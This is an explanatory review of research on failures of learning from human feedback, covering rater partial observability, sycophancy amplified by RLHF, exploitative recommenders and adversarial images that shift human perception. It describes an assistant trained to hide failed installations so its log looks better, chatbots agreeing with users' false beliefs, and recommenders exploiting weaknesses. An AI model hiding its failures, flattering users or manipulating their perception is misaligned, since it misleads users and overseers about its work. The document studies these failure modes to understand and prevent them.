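
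A direct translator can easily report a line's length. Reporting the diamond's location in ARC's vault example is harder but possible. A person may think of the diamond as "inside the vault" or "out of the country", while the predictor records what is at each point in space, so the translator checks every point and picks the matching description. But if a customer wants a lucky line, a direct translator has nothing to report, because an accurate model of the world has no variable for luck. A human simulator can still say which lines she would call lucky. Even with a better model of the world, someone has to decide whether she should get one of those lines or whatever she hoped the luck would bring her.

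*Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), formally describes a related complication. An AI keeps a summary of its situation, called a state, and updates it after each observation. A person keeps a different summary in mind, updates it in a different way, and attaches rewards to it rather than to the AI's state. The AI therefore has to infer what the person's states are and how much each is worth. If it assumes that the person's states match its own, it will attach the person's approval to the wrong things. For example, it may record "90 cm with fins" where the person recorded "108 cm".

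### Raters who see only part of the situation

People can also misjudge an outcome because they can't see all of it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns in that case. They assume a rater sees some of what an AI did, forms a belief about the rest, and compares outcomes by their expected value under that belief, with the usual random noise β. Standard RLHF treats these comparisons as judgments of what actually happened, so with unlimited data it trains the AI to maximise apparent value, the value the rater expects from what they can see.

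Lang and colleagues measure the rater's mistakes in each direction:

overestimate = max(0, apparent value − actual value)

underestimate = max(0, actual value − apparent value).

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if its average overestimate is larger and its apparent value is higher. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimate is smaller but its actual value is lower. Here the AI informs the rater better but gives up too much actual value to do so. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

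The main example is an assistant that installs software and leaves a log for the user to read. It first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 to the user. It can then stop, or try to install a second package, CUDA, which is worth 10 if the installation succeeds and −5 if it fails. It can also run the CUDA installation with error messages switched off. Hiding a failure this way lowers the value to the user by a further 1 and makes the log look exactly as if the assistant had stopped after the driver.

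Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and a user who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped or hid a failure. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth −5 in total, so the user rates this log at −2. In the second case in the table, CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and a user who sees the same log is 90% sure that the assistant hid a failure, so rates it at −4.4.

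| After installing the driver, the assistant | Actual value, first case | Apparent value, first case | Actual value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the best policy is to try CUDA and show any errors. Hiding them looks better, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide them, which is deceptive inflation. The user overrates each hidden failure by 3, and half of the attempts fail, so the average overestimate is 1.5. The assistant will hide errors unless the user is more than five-sixths sure that silence means a hidden failure.

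In the second case, greater suspicion leads to overjustification. The assistant should stop, because CUDA will probably fail. But stopping produces a silent log, which the user now distrusts, so RLHF trains the assistant to attempt the installation openly. It gives up 3.5 points of actual value to show that it isn't hiding anything. When Lang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of simulated users with these beliefs, the resulting assistants behaved as described in both cases.

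They also proved that if the events fully determine what the rater sees, and RLHF rejects a truly best policy in favour of one that isn't, the chosen policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the rejected one. The proof allows the rater to hold any beliefs, so it also applies when the evidence is in full view and the rater misreads it. For example, choosing the finned line over the plain 100 cm line raises the overestimate from 0 to 18 cm and the apparent length from 100 to 108 cm.

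### Modelling what the rater believed

If the learner knows what raters believe when they see each log, it can correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated users in four cases, all of which standard RLHF got wrong. The corrected learner chose the best policy in every case except the first in the table, where its policy still hid errors. In that case, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so the ratings determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. The learner can assign a very high value to successes with errors switched off and a low value to the others and still match every rating. The same ambiguity exists in the second case, and Lang and colleagues attributed the learner's success there to luck.

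Neither people nor engineers can realistically specify a belief about every possible course of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suppose instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or has a security flaw. An outcome's value is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the rater values it. The rating uses the same weights but applies them to the features the rater *believes* are present. A learner that knows those beliefs can work out the weights from the ratings, then apply them to the features that are actually present.

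Suppose a rater gives a 5 to a working program without noticing that it has a flaw. If she never notices a flaw in any program, her ratings can't show what she thinks of flaws, and a learner could conclude that she likes them. But if she gives a 2 to an otherwise identical program whose flaw she does notice, the learner can infer that a flaw is worth −3 to her and that the first program is really worth 2. She has to notice each kind of problem at least some of the time, though not in every case. This method can't correct for an error that nobody ever notices unless the engineers have some other information about what people value.

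The method also requires someone to specify the features, which involves a normative assumption. Lang and Forré point out that a model with the single feature "goodness" would fit any set of values and ratings. But the engineers could not say how much goodness each outcome contains without already knowing what the rater values.

Lang and Forré propose taking the features from two versions of a large AI model. One would represent outcomes as accurately as it could. The other would represent them as a typical rater would, perhaps because it is prompted to think like one or because it is an earlier, less capable version. Engineers would use the human ratings to fit a simple reward function to the second model's internal features, then apply that function to the first model's features. The scheme needs both of ARC's reporters, with a human simulator to interpret the ratings and something close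 to a direct translator to evaluate outcomes. Lang and Forré present the idea as preliminary and have not tested it. They note that a prompt may change what a model writes without changing how it represents the situation internally. In that case, the second model's features would represent flaws that raters had missed, and the reward function would be fitted as if the raters had approved of them.

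### Means mistaken for ends

People's beliefs can also affect their choices by shaping what they expect to happen next. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If health is her reason, an assistant that inferred this could look for a healthier ice cream, but one that inferred she enjoyed vegetables would cook more of them.

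Standard reward learning tends to mistake reward that people expect later for reward already received. Engineers show people short clips of an AI's behaviour and assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. But people also care about where a clip is heading, so they prefer one that ends close to the goal. The learner then credits the last position in the clip with reward that the person expected to come later. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people compare single steps in this way, and the comparisons link every situation to every other, the learned reward equals the person's estimate of future prospects plus a constant.

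Even a small amount of this confusion can be disastrous. Their example can be pictured as a waiting room, a corridor and a treasure room. Suppose that leaving the waiting room takes 100 steps on average, that each step in the corridor has a reward of −1, and that reaching the treasure earns 100 and sends the AI back to the waiting room. Repeating this circuit earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learner mistakenly gives the corridor a reward of 5, because people were pleased to see the AI on its way to the treasure. By this measure, standing in the corridor earns 5 per step and repeating the circuit earns about 1, so the AI stays in the corridor for good. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result.

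The example depends on the goal being hard to revisit and the corridor being easy to stay in. Van Roy describes a similar result in an early RLHF experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. People preferred clips in which the AI climbed, and the trained AI went to the top of the ladder and stopped there.

The theorems assume that people predict their future rewards correctly, so the error in these examples comes entirely from the learner. If people are wrong about how to get what they want, the same process puts their false belief into the learned goal. Suppose Alice takes a useless supplement because she thinks it is good for her. An assistant that treats the supplement as something she values in itself will keep buying it, even if the assistant has read every trial showing that the supplement doesn't work, because the trials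 have no bearing on the goal the assistant has learned.

As a remedy, Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring each clip by the reward it contains plus the future reward the person expects from its last position, and learning the two quantities separately from the same choices. An assistant that kept them separate could correct Alice's belief about the supplement and still serve her wish to be healthy. But it would have to separate them very cleanly, because in the corridor example a reward of 5 where there should have been −1 was enough to keep the AI from the treasure.

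## How optimisation enlarges a small bias

In the corridor example the learned reward was badly wrong, but a slightly wrong reward can also do harm if training pushes hard enough on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the example of a user who asks a chatbot whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it can. It can't. Suppose that raters compare answers that agree with this user and answers that correct them, and that enough raters share the misconception for the agreeing answer to win 55% of the time. With β set to 1, a reward model that fits these comparisons exactly will score agreement higher by

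ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20.

Each unit of optimisation pressure η then multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by 55/45, or about 1.22. The table shows how often the chatbot agrees after training, depending on how often it agreed before. Its figures are for the case where all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers have another.

| Optimisation pressure | Agreed 50% of the time before | Agreed 10% of the time before | Agreed 1% of the time before |
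|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 55% | 12% | 1.2% |
| η = 5 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| η = 10 | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| η = 20 | 98% | 86% | 36% |

The reward model has measured the raters' bias correctly, so the growth comes from the training. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the trained model reproduces the raters' split only if η is 1 and the original model had no preference between the answers. With no penalty for drifting from the original model, the trained model gives the majority's answer every time, even if the raters split 51% to 49%. Xiao and colleagues worry that minority tastes will disappear, but the arithmetic is the same for mistakes, because the training uses only the scores. They propose a different penalty that would reproduce the raters' split. In the muscle example, it would keep the false answer at 55%.

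Developers usually state the strength of the penalty, which is 1/η. Xiao and colleagues tried strengths from 0.1 to 1, so η ran from 1 to 10. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) discusses a strength of 0.001, or an η of 1,000, at which a perfectly optimised model would give effectively a single answer. These values are hard to compare across reward models, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling η.

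A 55% preference for agreement is realistic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded the answers in three public datasets of human comparisons by how much they validated the user. People preferred the more validating answer about 59% of the time in two of the datasets and 52% in the third. But many of the users were right, which means much of this preference was for answers that were better.

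### Which answers gain from training

Shapira and colleagues' theory covers cases in which scores vary within each group. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the original model gives answer y, and r(y) for the answer's score. The exponential formula for the ideal result of training then reads

π_η(y) = π₀(y) e^(η r(y)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(η r) over the original model's answers, and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Let A(y) be 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

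change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(A, e^(η r)) / Z.

The covariance, which they calculate over the original model's answers, is positive if agreeing answers tend to carry larger weights e^(η r). If p is the original share of agreeing answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, the same change is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

In the muscle example at η = 5, the average weights are 2.73 and 1, and Z is 1.86. The share therefore rises by 0.25 × 1.73 / 1.86, or 0.23, from 50% to 73%.

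The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the original model is undecided and close to zero when it almost always gives the same answer. This is why a chatbot that originally agreed 1% of the time still agrees only 7% of the time at η = 10. A model that knows the facts and rarely defers to the user is therefore fairly safe from a small bias, unless the optimisation pressure is very high.

At low pressure, e^(η r) is close to 1 + ηr, so the change is roughly

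η × p(1 − p) × mean reward gap,

where the mean reward gap is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. In the example this comes to 5 percentage points for each unit of η. An engineer could therefore have the original model write some answers, compare the average scores of the two groups, and predict which way a little training would push it.

At high pressure, predictions based on average scores can be wrong. Suppose that one correction in a hundred explains the facts so well that it scores 2, and that the rest score just below zero, so corrections still average 0. Agreeing answers all score 0.20, as before. Starting from 50%, the share of agreeing answers is now 54% at η = 1, 50% at η = 2, 27% at η = 3 and 1% at η = 5. The weights grow exponentially with the score, so the excellent corrections eventually outweigh all the other answers as η rises.

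Rare answers can also make the chatbot less truthful. If the two groups swap scores, corrections score higher on average, but one agreeing answer in a hundred is so appealing that it scores 2. A little training then makes the chatbot more truthful, but training at η = 5 makes it agree 99% of the time. Shapira and colleagues plotted the scores for three prompts and found distributions that were skewed to different degrees, so this kind of reversal could happen with real reward models. The most persuasive wrong answer the model can find may therefore matter more for illusions than the average scores do.

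### From raters to scores

To connect the reward gap with the people who supplied the data, Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic. A mixed pair consists of one agreeing answer and one correcting answer to the same prompt. If P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing one, then

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs.

If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, the mean reward gap equals B. In the muscle example, both are 0.20.

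B is an average of log-odds, so its sign doesn't always match the majority's preference. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and that the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but B is −0.09 because the fawning answer's heavy losses outweigh the narrow wins of the other nine. By the low-pressure rule, training should make the chatbot agree less than it did before training, but here that holds only while η is very small, below about 0.1. Above that, training has removed enough of the fawning answers that the more popular ones raise the overall rate of agreement. At η = 1, a chatbot that started at 50% agrees 57% of the time.

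Real preferences seldom fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is clearly positive, at 0.32, but the best-fitting scores slightly favour correction. Such cases require the model to fit badly. If its predictions for mixed pairs are wrong by ε on average, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, then

mean reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

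With a B of 0.20 and probabilities between 20% and 80%, the scores are certain to favour agreement if the average error is below 3.2 percentage points.

B measures a bias towards whatever the user believes. Raters could favour agreement with a user who thinks a tax cut will help the economy and also with one who thinks it will hurt. Balancing a dataset between the two sides of an argument would not remove this bias, and a reward model could learn from it that agreeing with the user is good in general.

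Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement with a false belief because they find it kinder or more supportive, or because they hold the belief themselves. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, and they conjecture that using separate raters would reduce it. For false claims about moral or personal matters, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the more validating answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts. The margin was 3 points in a dataset from Anthropic, whose crowdworkers imagined that they had written the requests, and −2 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators were recruited in five countries. This fits the conjecture, although the datasets differ in many other ways. Separate raters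 would help much less with an illusion that almost everyone has, because they would make the same mistake as the user.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without any further training. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. If every agreeing answer scores higher than every correction, the user sees a correction only when all N answers are corrections, so

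share of agreeing answers = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

For the muscle question, if p is one half, choosing the best of four gives an agreeing answer 94% of the time. The result would be the same whether raters preferred agreement 50.1% or 99% of the time, because ranking does not depend on the size of the gap.

More generally, if no two answers tie, selection multiplies the probability of an answer by N × U^(N−1), where U is the fraction of the original model's answers that score no higher. With N at 4, the best answer becomes four times as likely and the median answer becomes half as likely. Shapira and colleagues use this to prove a covariance identity like the one for training, with U^(N−1) in place of the exponential weight.

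The 94% depends heavily on the assumption that answers differ only in whether they agree. Real answers also differ in clarity, length and much else. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages are still 0.20 apart. The best of four answers then usually scores highest for some reason other than agreement, and it agrees with the user only 55% of the time. Even the best of 64 agrees only about 62% of the time. The exponential formula still gives 73% at η = 5 and 88% at η = 10, because equal spreads multiply m₁ and m₀ by the same factor. But at η = 10, typical answers would have to score ten standard deviations above the original average, and a real model would be very unlikely to write any that did.

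The theory is idealised in other ways too. It describes a reward model with infinite data and no limit on what it can represent, and a language model that reaches the exact optimum. In practice, developers have finite comparisons, networks of limited capacity and training runs that stop early. The trained model may also find answers that score highly only because of chance errors in the reward model. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that these complications could alter the predicted effect. The theorems about raters also treat agreement as all or nothing, though an answer can hedge or leave out the awkward fact.

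### Tests on real models

To find out how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues built prompts from questions in standard knowledge tests. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user challenges the answer the chatbot has just given. A language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Public reward models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, then scored all the answers.

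Answers that agreed with the user had a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The proportion was similar across reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the chatbot. On the other 60–70%, corrections scored higher, so a little optimisation should make a chatbot *more* willing to contradict the user.

The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less often on the others. This is good evidence that a gap measured on one model's answers also predicts how selection changes another's. But the test is fairly easy, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers.

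They also compared one chatbot before and after reinforcement learning and found it more sycophantic afterwards, meaning more likely to endorse a user's view even when that view was wrong. Sycophancy can increase overall even if the reward favours agreement on only a minority of prompts, provided the reward gaps on those prompts are large or the original model was undecided on them.

Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone, so some of the measured gap may reflect style. The instruction to support the user could produce warmer and more confident prose, which reward models may score higher whether or not it is true. In one of the three prompts they show, the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is nothing to correct. They also didn't measure the biases of the people whose comparisons had trained the reward models, so only the proofs support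 the link between B and the reward gap.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked how a bias grew during training, using an AI judge in place of human raters. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and had another AI write scoring instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, they wrote instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. They then trained a small language model (3 billion parameters) under each set of instructions.

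After 10 steps of training, models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The difference was 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, when the averages were 39.9% and 36.9%. The bias grew with training, as the theory predicts, but by far less than in the muscle example, even though the researchers had chosen these values because they expected a large effect. With 20 values chosen at random, some differences were positive and others negative.

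Optimisation can also increase agreement when the comparisons do not favour it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before training on comparisons and 32% of the time afterwards. The training used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

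Yet agreement was about equally common in the preferred and the rejected answers. When only one of the two endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer just 10.6% of the time. The cause seems to be who wrote the answers. In about half of the data, a larger language model had written every preferred answer and a smaller one from the same family had written every rejected answer. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on those pairs alone made OLMo give in 35% of the time, and training with the labels reversed lowered that to 0.6%. Almost none of the examples included a user disputing a fact, so OLMo must have learned to give in from subtler differences between the two models' answers.

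This result is compatible with the covariance identity, which holds for any reward, including one that a model learns implicitly. But it limits the use of B, because B assumes that raters have compared answers to the prompt in question, and OLMo's training data contained hardly any prompts like the ones in the test. An engineer who checked the labels for a bias towards agreement would have found nothing wrong, but the trained model would still have become more sycophantic. Blank and colleagues trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and measured only one kind of sycophancy.

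### A recommender that exploits its users

Selection can also enlarge the effect of a bias when nobody rates anything. The video recommender that Gorman and Armstrong simulated picks one video a day from 1,000 new ones, and its goal is to get the user to watch to the end. Five numbers describe features of the video that people value, such as genre and storyline, and five more describe its tricks, such as cliffhangers. Each user has five matching preferences and five matching weaknesses, and all of these numbers lie between 0 and 1.

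Let V be the squared distance between the video and the user's preferences, and W the squared distance between the video and the user's weaknesses. Then

probability of watching to the end = e^(−V − W)

value to the user of watching = 10 − 100V.

Not watching has a value of 0, which represents the value of whatever else the user would have done. So a video is worth watching only if V is below 0.1, and W doesn't affect its value.

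Gorman and Armstrong compared five recommenders and averaged the results over 150 simulated users. Four of the recommenders always pick the video the user is most likely to finish, and learn from what the user watches. One of these starts with no information about the user, one with the user's preferences, one with the user's weaknesses and one with both. The fifth, which they call aligned, picks the video that best fits the user's preferences.

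The recommender that knows everything gets people to finish about 77% of its videos, and the aligned one about 46%. But the average value to the user is about −2.4 for the first, which leaves users worse off than if they had done something else, and about +3 for the second. If unfinished videos count as 0, these averages work out to −3.1 and +6.5 per finished video.

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI is more dangerous if it knows people's irrationalities than if it knows their values, because an AI that knows only their values has to offer them some of what they want. In the simulation, knowing users' preferences and knowing their weaknesses are equally useful for getting videos watched. But at first, of the four recommenders, the one that knows the preferences harms its users least and the one that knows the weaknesses harms them most.

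Both halves of this result follow from the formulas. V and W affect the probability of watching in the same way, so knowledge of preferences and knowledge of weaknesses must give the recommender the same power. The value to the user depends only on V, so a video chosen to fit someone's preferences must on average do them more good than one chosen to fit their weaknesses. The simulation illustrates this argument but gives no independent evidence for it. In real life, one kind of knowledge might be much easier to get or use than the other. Gorman and Armstrong also point out that people may suffer from being exploited, which would make knowledge of their weaknesses more harmful than it is in the model.

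Whether users lose out overall depends on the number 10 in the value formula, which sets how good a video has to be to beat the alternatives. If it were 15, the recommender that knows everything would no longer harm users. It would provide an average value of about +1.5, compared with about +5.3 for the aligned recommender.

In the simulation, the recommender's goal also seems to matter more than what information it starts with. As the four recommenders that maximise viewing learn about their users, they all converge on the same average value of about −2.4. Teaching one of them users' preferences first only delays the harm, because it still maximises viewing and learns users' weaknesses from what they watch. Gorman and Armstrong describe the aligned recommender as omniscient too, so its different goal explains why it serves users better than the omniscient recommender that maximises viewing.

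## Experiments on human vision and memory

The simulated recommender could exploit its users because their weaknesses were five numbers in a formula. A learner that deals with real people has no such formula, so it would have to search for their errors using an imperfect model of human judgment. Several groups have tested whether this kind of search works, mostly with images, but none of them trained a value learner. The researchers set their programs the task of finding misleading images, whereas a value learner would produce such images only as a side effect of seeking favourable judgments. The experiments can therefore show which human errors a search can find, but not how often a learner would come across them on its own.

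### Networks that build illusions

A grey square looks darker on a white background than on a black one. *Synthesizing Visual Illusions Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that generates new backgrounds with the same effect. A neural network called the generator produces a background, and the program pastes two identical grey squares onto it. A model of human vision then processes the picture, and the generator scores better the more the two squares differ in the processed version. Another network checks that the background resembles photographs of real textures.

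The researchers tried two stand-ins for human vision: ODOG, a model of brightness perception that vision scientists designed to match what people see, and a small network trained only to remove blur and noise from images, without any data on human judgments. Ten observers looked at 100 of the resulting pictures and picked the square that looked lighter, or neither. They picked the square designed to look lighter 69.5% of the time, saw no difference 22.8% of the time, and picked the other square 7.7% of the time. They picked the intended square almost as often in pictures made with the small network (67.8%) as in those made with ODOG (71.2%).

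Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute illusions to a visual system that is tuned to ordinary scenes and goes wrong on pictures with unusual statistics. This could explain why a network for cleaning up images shares a human illusion, since it also learns from ordinary images. If so, a learner could still develop illusions from the images alone, even if people's mistaken answers were removed from its training data.

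The texture check was necessary for variety. When the researchers removed it and started with an untrained generator, the search for the biggest error was soon producing only versions of the textbook illusion, which has been in the scientific literature since at least 1865. This took only a few rounds of training. For squares filled with diagonal stripes, the program also found a background that misled the network standing in for human viewers but was too weak to produce an illusion in a human observer.

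Five years later, in *The Art of Deception*, Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2024) put illusions into realistic pictures using a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, their program adjusted the picture so that two identical patches would shift towards different colours or shades in the model's intermediate image. Fifteen observers judged whether the patches matched. The observers reported a difference in 64% of cases for the 40 pictures designed to deceive them, and in 13% for 40 control pictures.

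*Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to measure how closely denoising networks follow human vision. It reports a correlation of 0.78 between a network's internal activity and the strength of the grey-square illusion at each point in the image. The illusion strengths came from FLODOG, a computer model of human brightness perception, not from new tests on people. The correlation was about zero for colour illusions, but FLODOG doesn't apply to colour, so this result can't show whether the network shares those illusions.

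### Small changes that tip a choice

Engineers have known since 2013 that they can make a neural network mislabel a photograph by changing it very slightly. They adjust the pixels step by step to raise the network's score for the wrong label. The result looks to most people like the original with faint noise. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these changes influence people too.

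In their cleanest experiment, participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. The researchers had altered one version to raise networks' scores for one label, such as "cat", and the other to raise their scores for a second label, such as "truck". The photograph itself could show something unrelated, such as an omelette. In some blocks of trials participants were asked which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. The limit on the change to any colour value ranged from 2 to 16 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. At the 2-level limit, people chose the version altered towards the label in the question 52% of the time, while a network that had not been used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. Across all the limits, people's choices shifted by about 6 percentage points on average.

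Another experiment ruled out the possibility that people were just choosing the noisier version. It compared an altered photograph with one that had the same alteration flipped left to right. Flipping kept the amount of noise the same, but the alteration no longer lined up with the picture. People still tended to choose the unflipped version.

People still recognise an omelette despite these changes, which influence their choices only when nothing else in the two pictures favours either answer. But annotators often compare answers that are almost equally good. If the two versions were otherwise equal, training at η = 10 would turn the 52% into 69% for a model that started out undecided.

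### Moving people from one category to another

The effect was far larger when researchers changed the network that guided the search. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used robust artificial neural networks (ANNs), meaning networks that had gone through adversarial training. In this training, engineers alter each image, within a small limit, in whatever way most damages the network's answer, and train the network to give the right label anyway.

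The researchers recruited 119 people online. In each trial an image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then chose one of nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. Some images were unaltered photographs. For the others, a program had used a network to alter a photograph, pushing it away from its own category or towards one of the other eight.

To limit the changes, the researchers treated each image as a list of 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1 and measured the straight-line distance between the original list and the altered one:

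distance = √(sum of the squared changes).

They mostly used a limit of 30, which they call the pixel budget. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. A distance of 30, spread evenly, would change every colour value by about 8% of its range (20 levels out of 255). These changes were therefore larger than those in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments. Random changes of this size hardly affect which animal people report.

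Image changes guided by a robust network strongly affected what people reported seeing. When the changes were meant only to disrupt recognition, about 90% of reports no longer named the original animal. When they were meant to make people see a particular other animal, people named that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes guided by an ordinary network barely disrupted people's reports and did not move them towards the target animal. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, within the same limit on image changes, did not move reports towards it either.

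The method also worked on pictures unlike those the network had learned from. People named the target 55% of the time when the program started from assorted pictures collected online, and 70% of the time when it started from pure noise. Brief viewing doesn't seem to explain the results, because the disruption was about the same from 100 to 800 milliseconds. But Gaziv and colleagues did not test what people would report after studying an image for a minute.

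These reports are less clearly mistakes than those about the grey squares. A light meter can confirm that the two squares are identical, but no instrument can confirm that an altered photograph still shows a dog when most people call it a bird. It may just be an odd picture of a bird. Gaziv and colleagues count any departure from the original label as an error, which is a convention. The experiment is strong evidence that a search can control what people report, but weaker evidence that it deceives them.

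### Why a better model finds more human errors

A search changes whatever raises the model's score fastest. An ordinary network relies partly on faint patterns that happen to predict the label in its training photographs but people hardly notice. The search exploits those patterns, so the network's answer changes while people's answers stay the same. Adversarial training makes the faint patterns unreliable, so the network has to depend on larger features, such as outlines and body parts. The search can then change the network's answer only by altering features that people also use.

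The same reasoning applies to any model of human judgment. The model will make some errors that people also make and some that they don't, and a search will exploit both. As engineers remove the errors that people don't make, a larger share of what the search finds will also mislead people. Making the model more accurate therefore doesn't protect people if the learner uses it to seek favourable judgments.

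The experiments support this explanation, with some exceptions. Gaziv and colleagues found that a network trained to withstand only very small changes was less effective at shifting people's answers than one trained to withstand somewhat larger ones. But training against still larger changes made the network less effective again, so more robustness does not always mean a closer match to people. Even the best network did not fully match people, who needed a change about twice as large as a similar network did for their answers to shift by the same amount.

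Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which builds its description of an image from small neighbouring regions, with a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts directly. The self-attention network relied somewhat more on shape, as people do. When participants saw altered images from both networks, they more often judged the self-attention network's version closer to the target category. But when the researchers tested the networks separately, the difference in their influence on participants was too small to be clear.

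Evidence from monkeys is also mixed. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, altered pictures of human faces to make face-selective neurons in two macaques respond as they would to a monkey face. Alterations designed to fool a collection of 14 ordinary networks had essentially no effect on the neurons or on human observers. The researchers also built a model that predicted the responses of 22 neurons and used it to guide the alterations. With the largest alterations, 19% of these images produced neural responses that resembled responses to monkey faces. The figure was 10% for blending in the nearest monkey face, and 21% for a network that had learned to turn human faces into monkey faces without neural data.

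In the opposite direction, from monkey to human, blending was the best method and worked on 69% of images once the researchers had aligned the two faces. Blending had failed for Gaziv and colleagues, but they picked the second photograph at random, while Yuan and colleagues picked the closest of 250 faces and allowed larger changes. A good model of the observer seems most useful when there is no simple way to produce the desired judgment.

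### How far people and networks agree

Researchers had challenged earlier claims that people and networks make the same mistakes. In 2019 Chaz Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou reported that about 90% of their participants agreed with ordinary networks about images that looked like abstract patterns. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*. In the experiment with the most answer options, a participant counted as agreeing after matching the network on just 2 of 48 images. On average, participants matched it on 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance. Under the original counting method, 45% of participants would have counted as agreeing with the network even if they had not seen the images.

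People's agreement with the network also depended heavily on the answer options. One image contained a glowing orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano". If the other three options were chosen at random from a list, "volcano" might be the only one that fitted. Dujmović and colleagues also tried more competitive options, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Over ten images, agreement was 49.8% with random options and 28.5% with competitive ones, compared with 25% expected by chance. For images that looked like television static, people did no better than chance, although the networks labelled them confidently.

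The later experiments on altered photographs avoid most of these problems. Gaziv and colleagues offered the same nine answers every time, and the original animal was always among them as a strong competitor. They also altered each photograph toward each of the eight other animals, so a lucky choice of image couldn't explain the results. Some people who answered "dog" might still have preferred "wolf" or "bear" if they had been offered it. In Veerabadran and colleagues' experiment, people saw the same pair of images under two different questions, so a general preference for one image would have cancelled out. In the test of the 2019 illusion generator, people could answer that they saw no difference.

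These findings also conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Dujmović and colleagues studied ordinary networks, and Gaziv and colleagues likewise found that ordinary networks had almost no effect on people. The 52% that Veerabadran and colleagues measured is a real but small effect.

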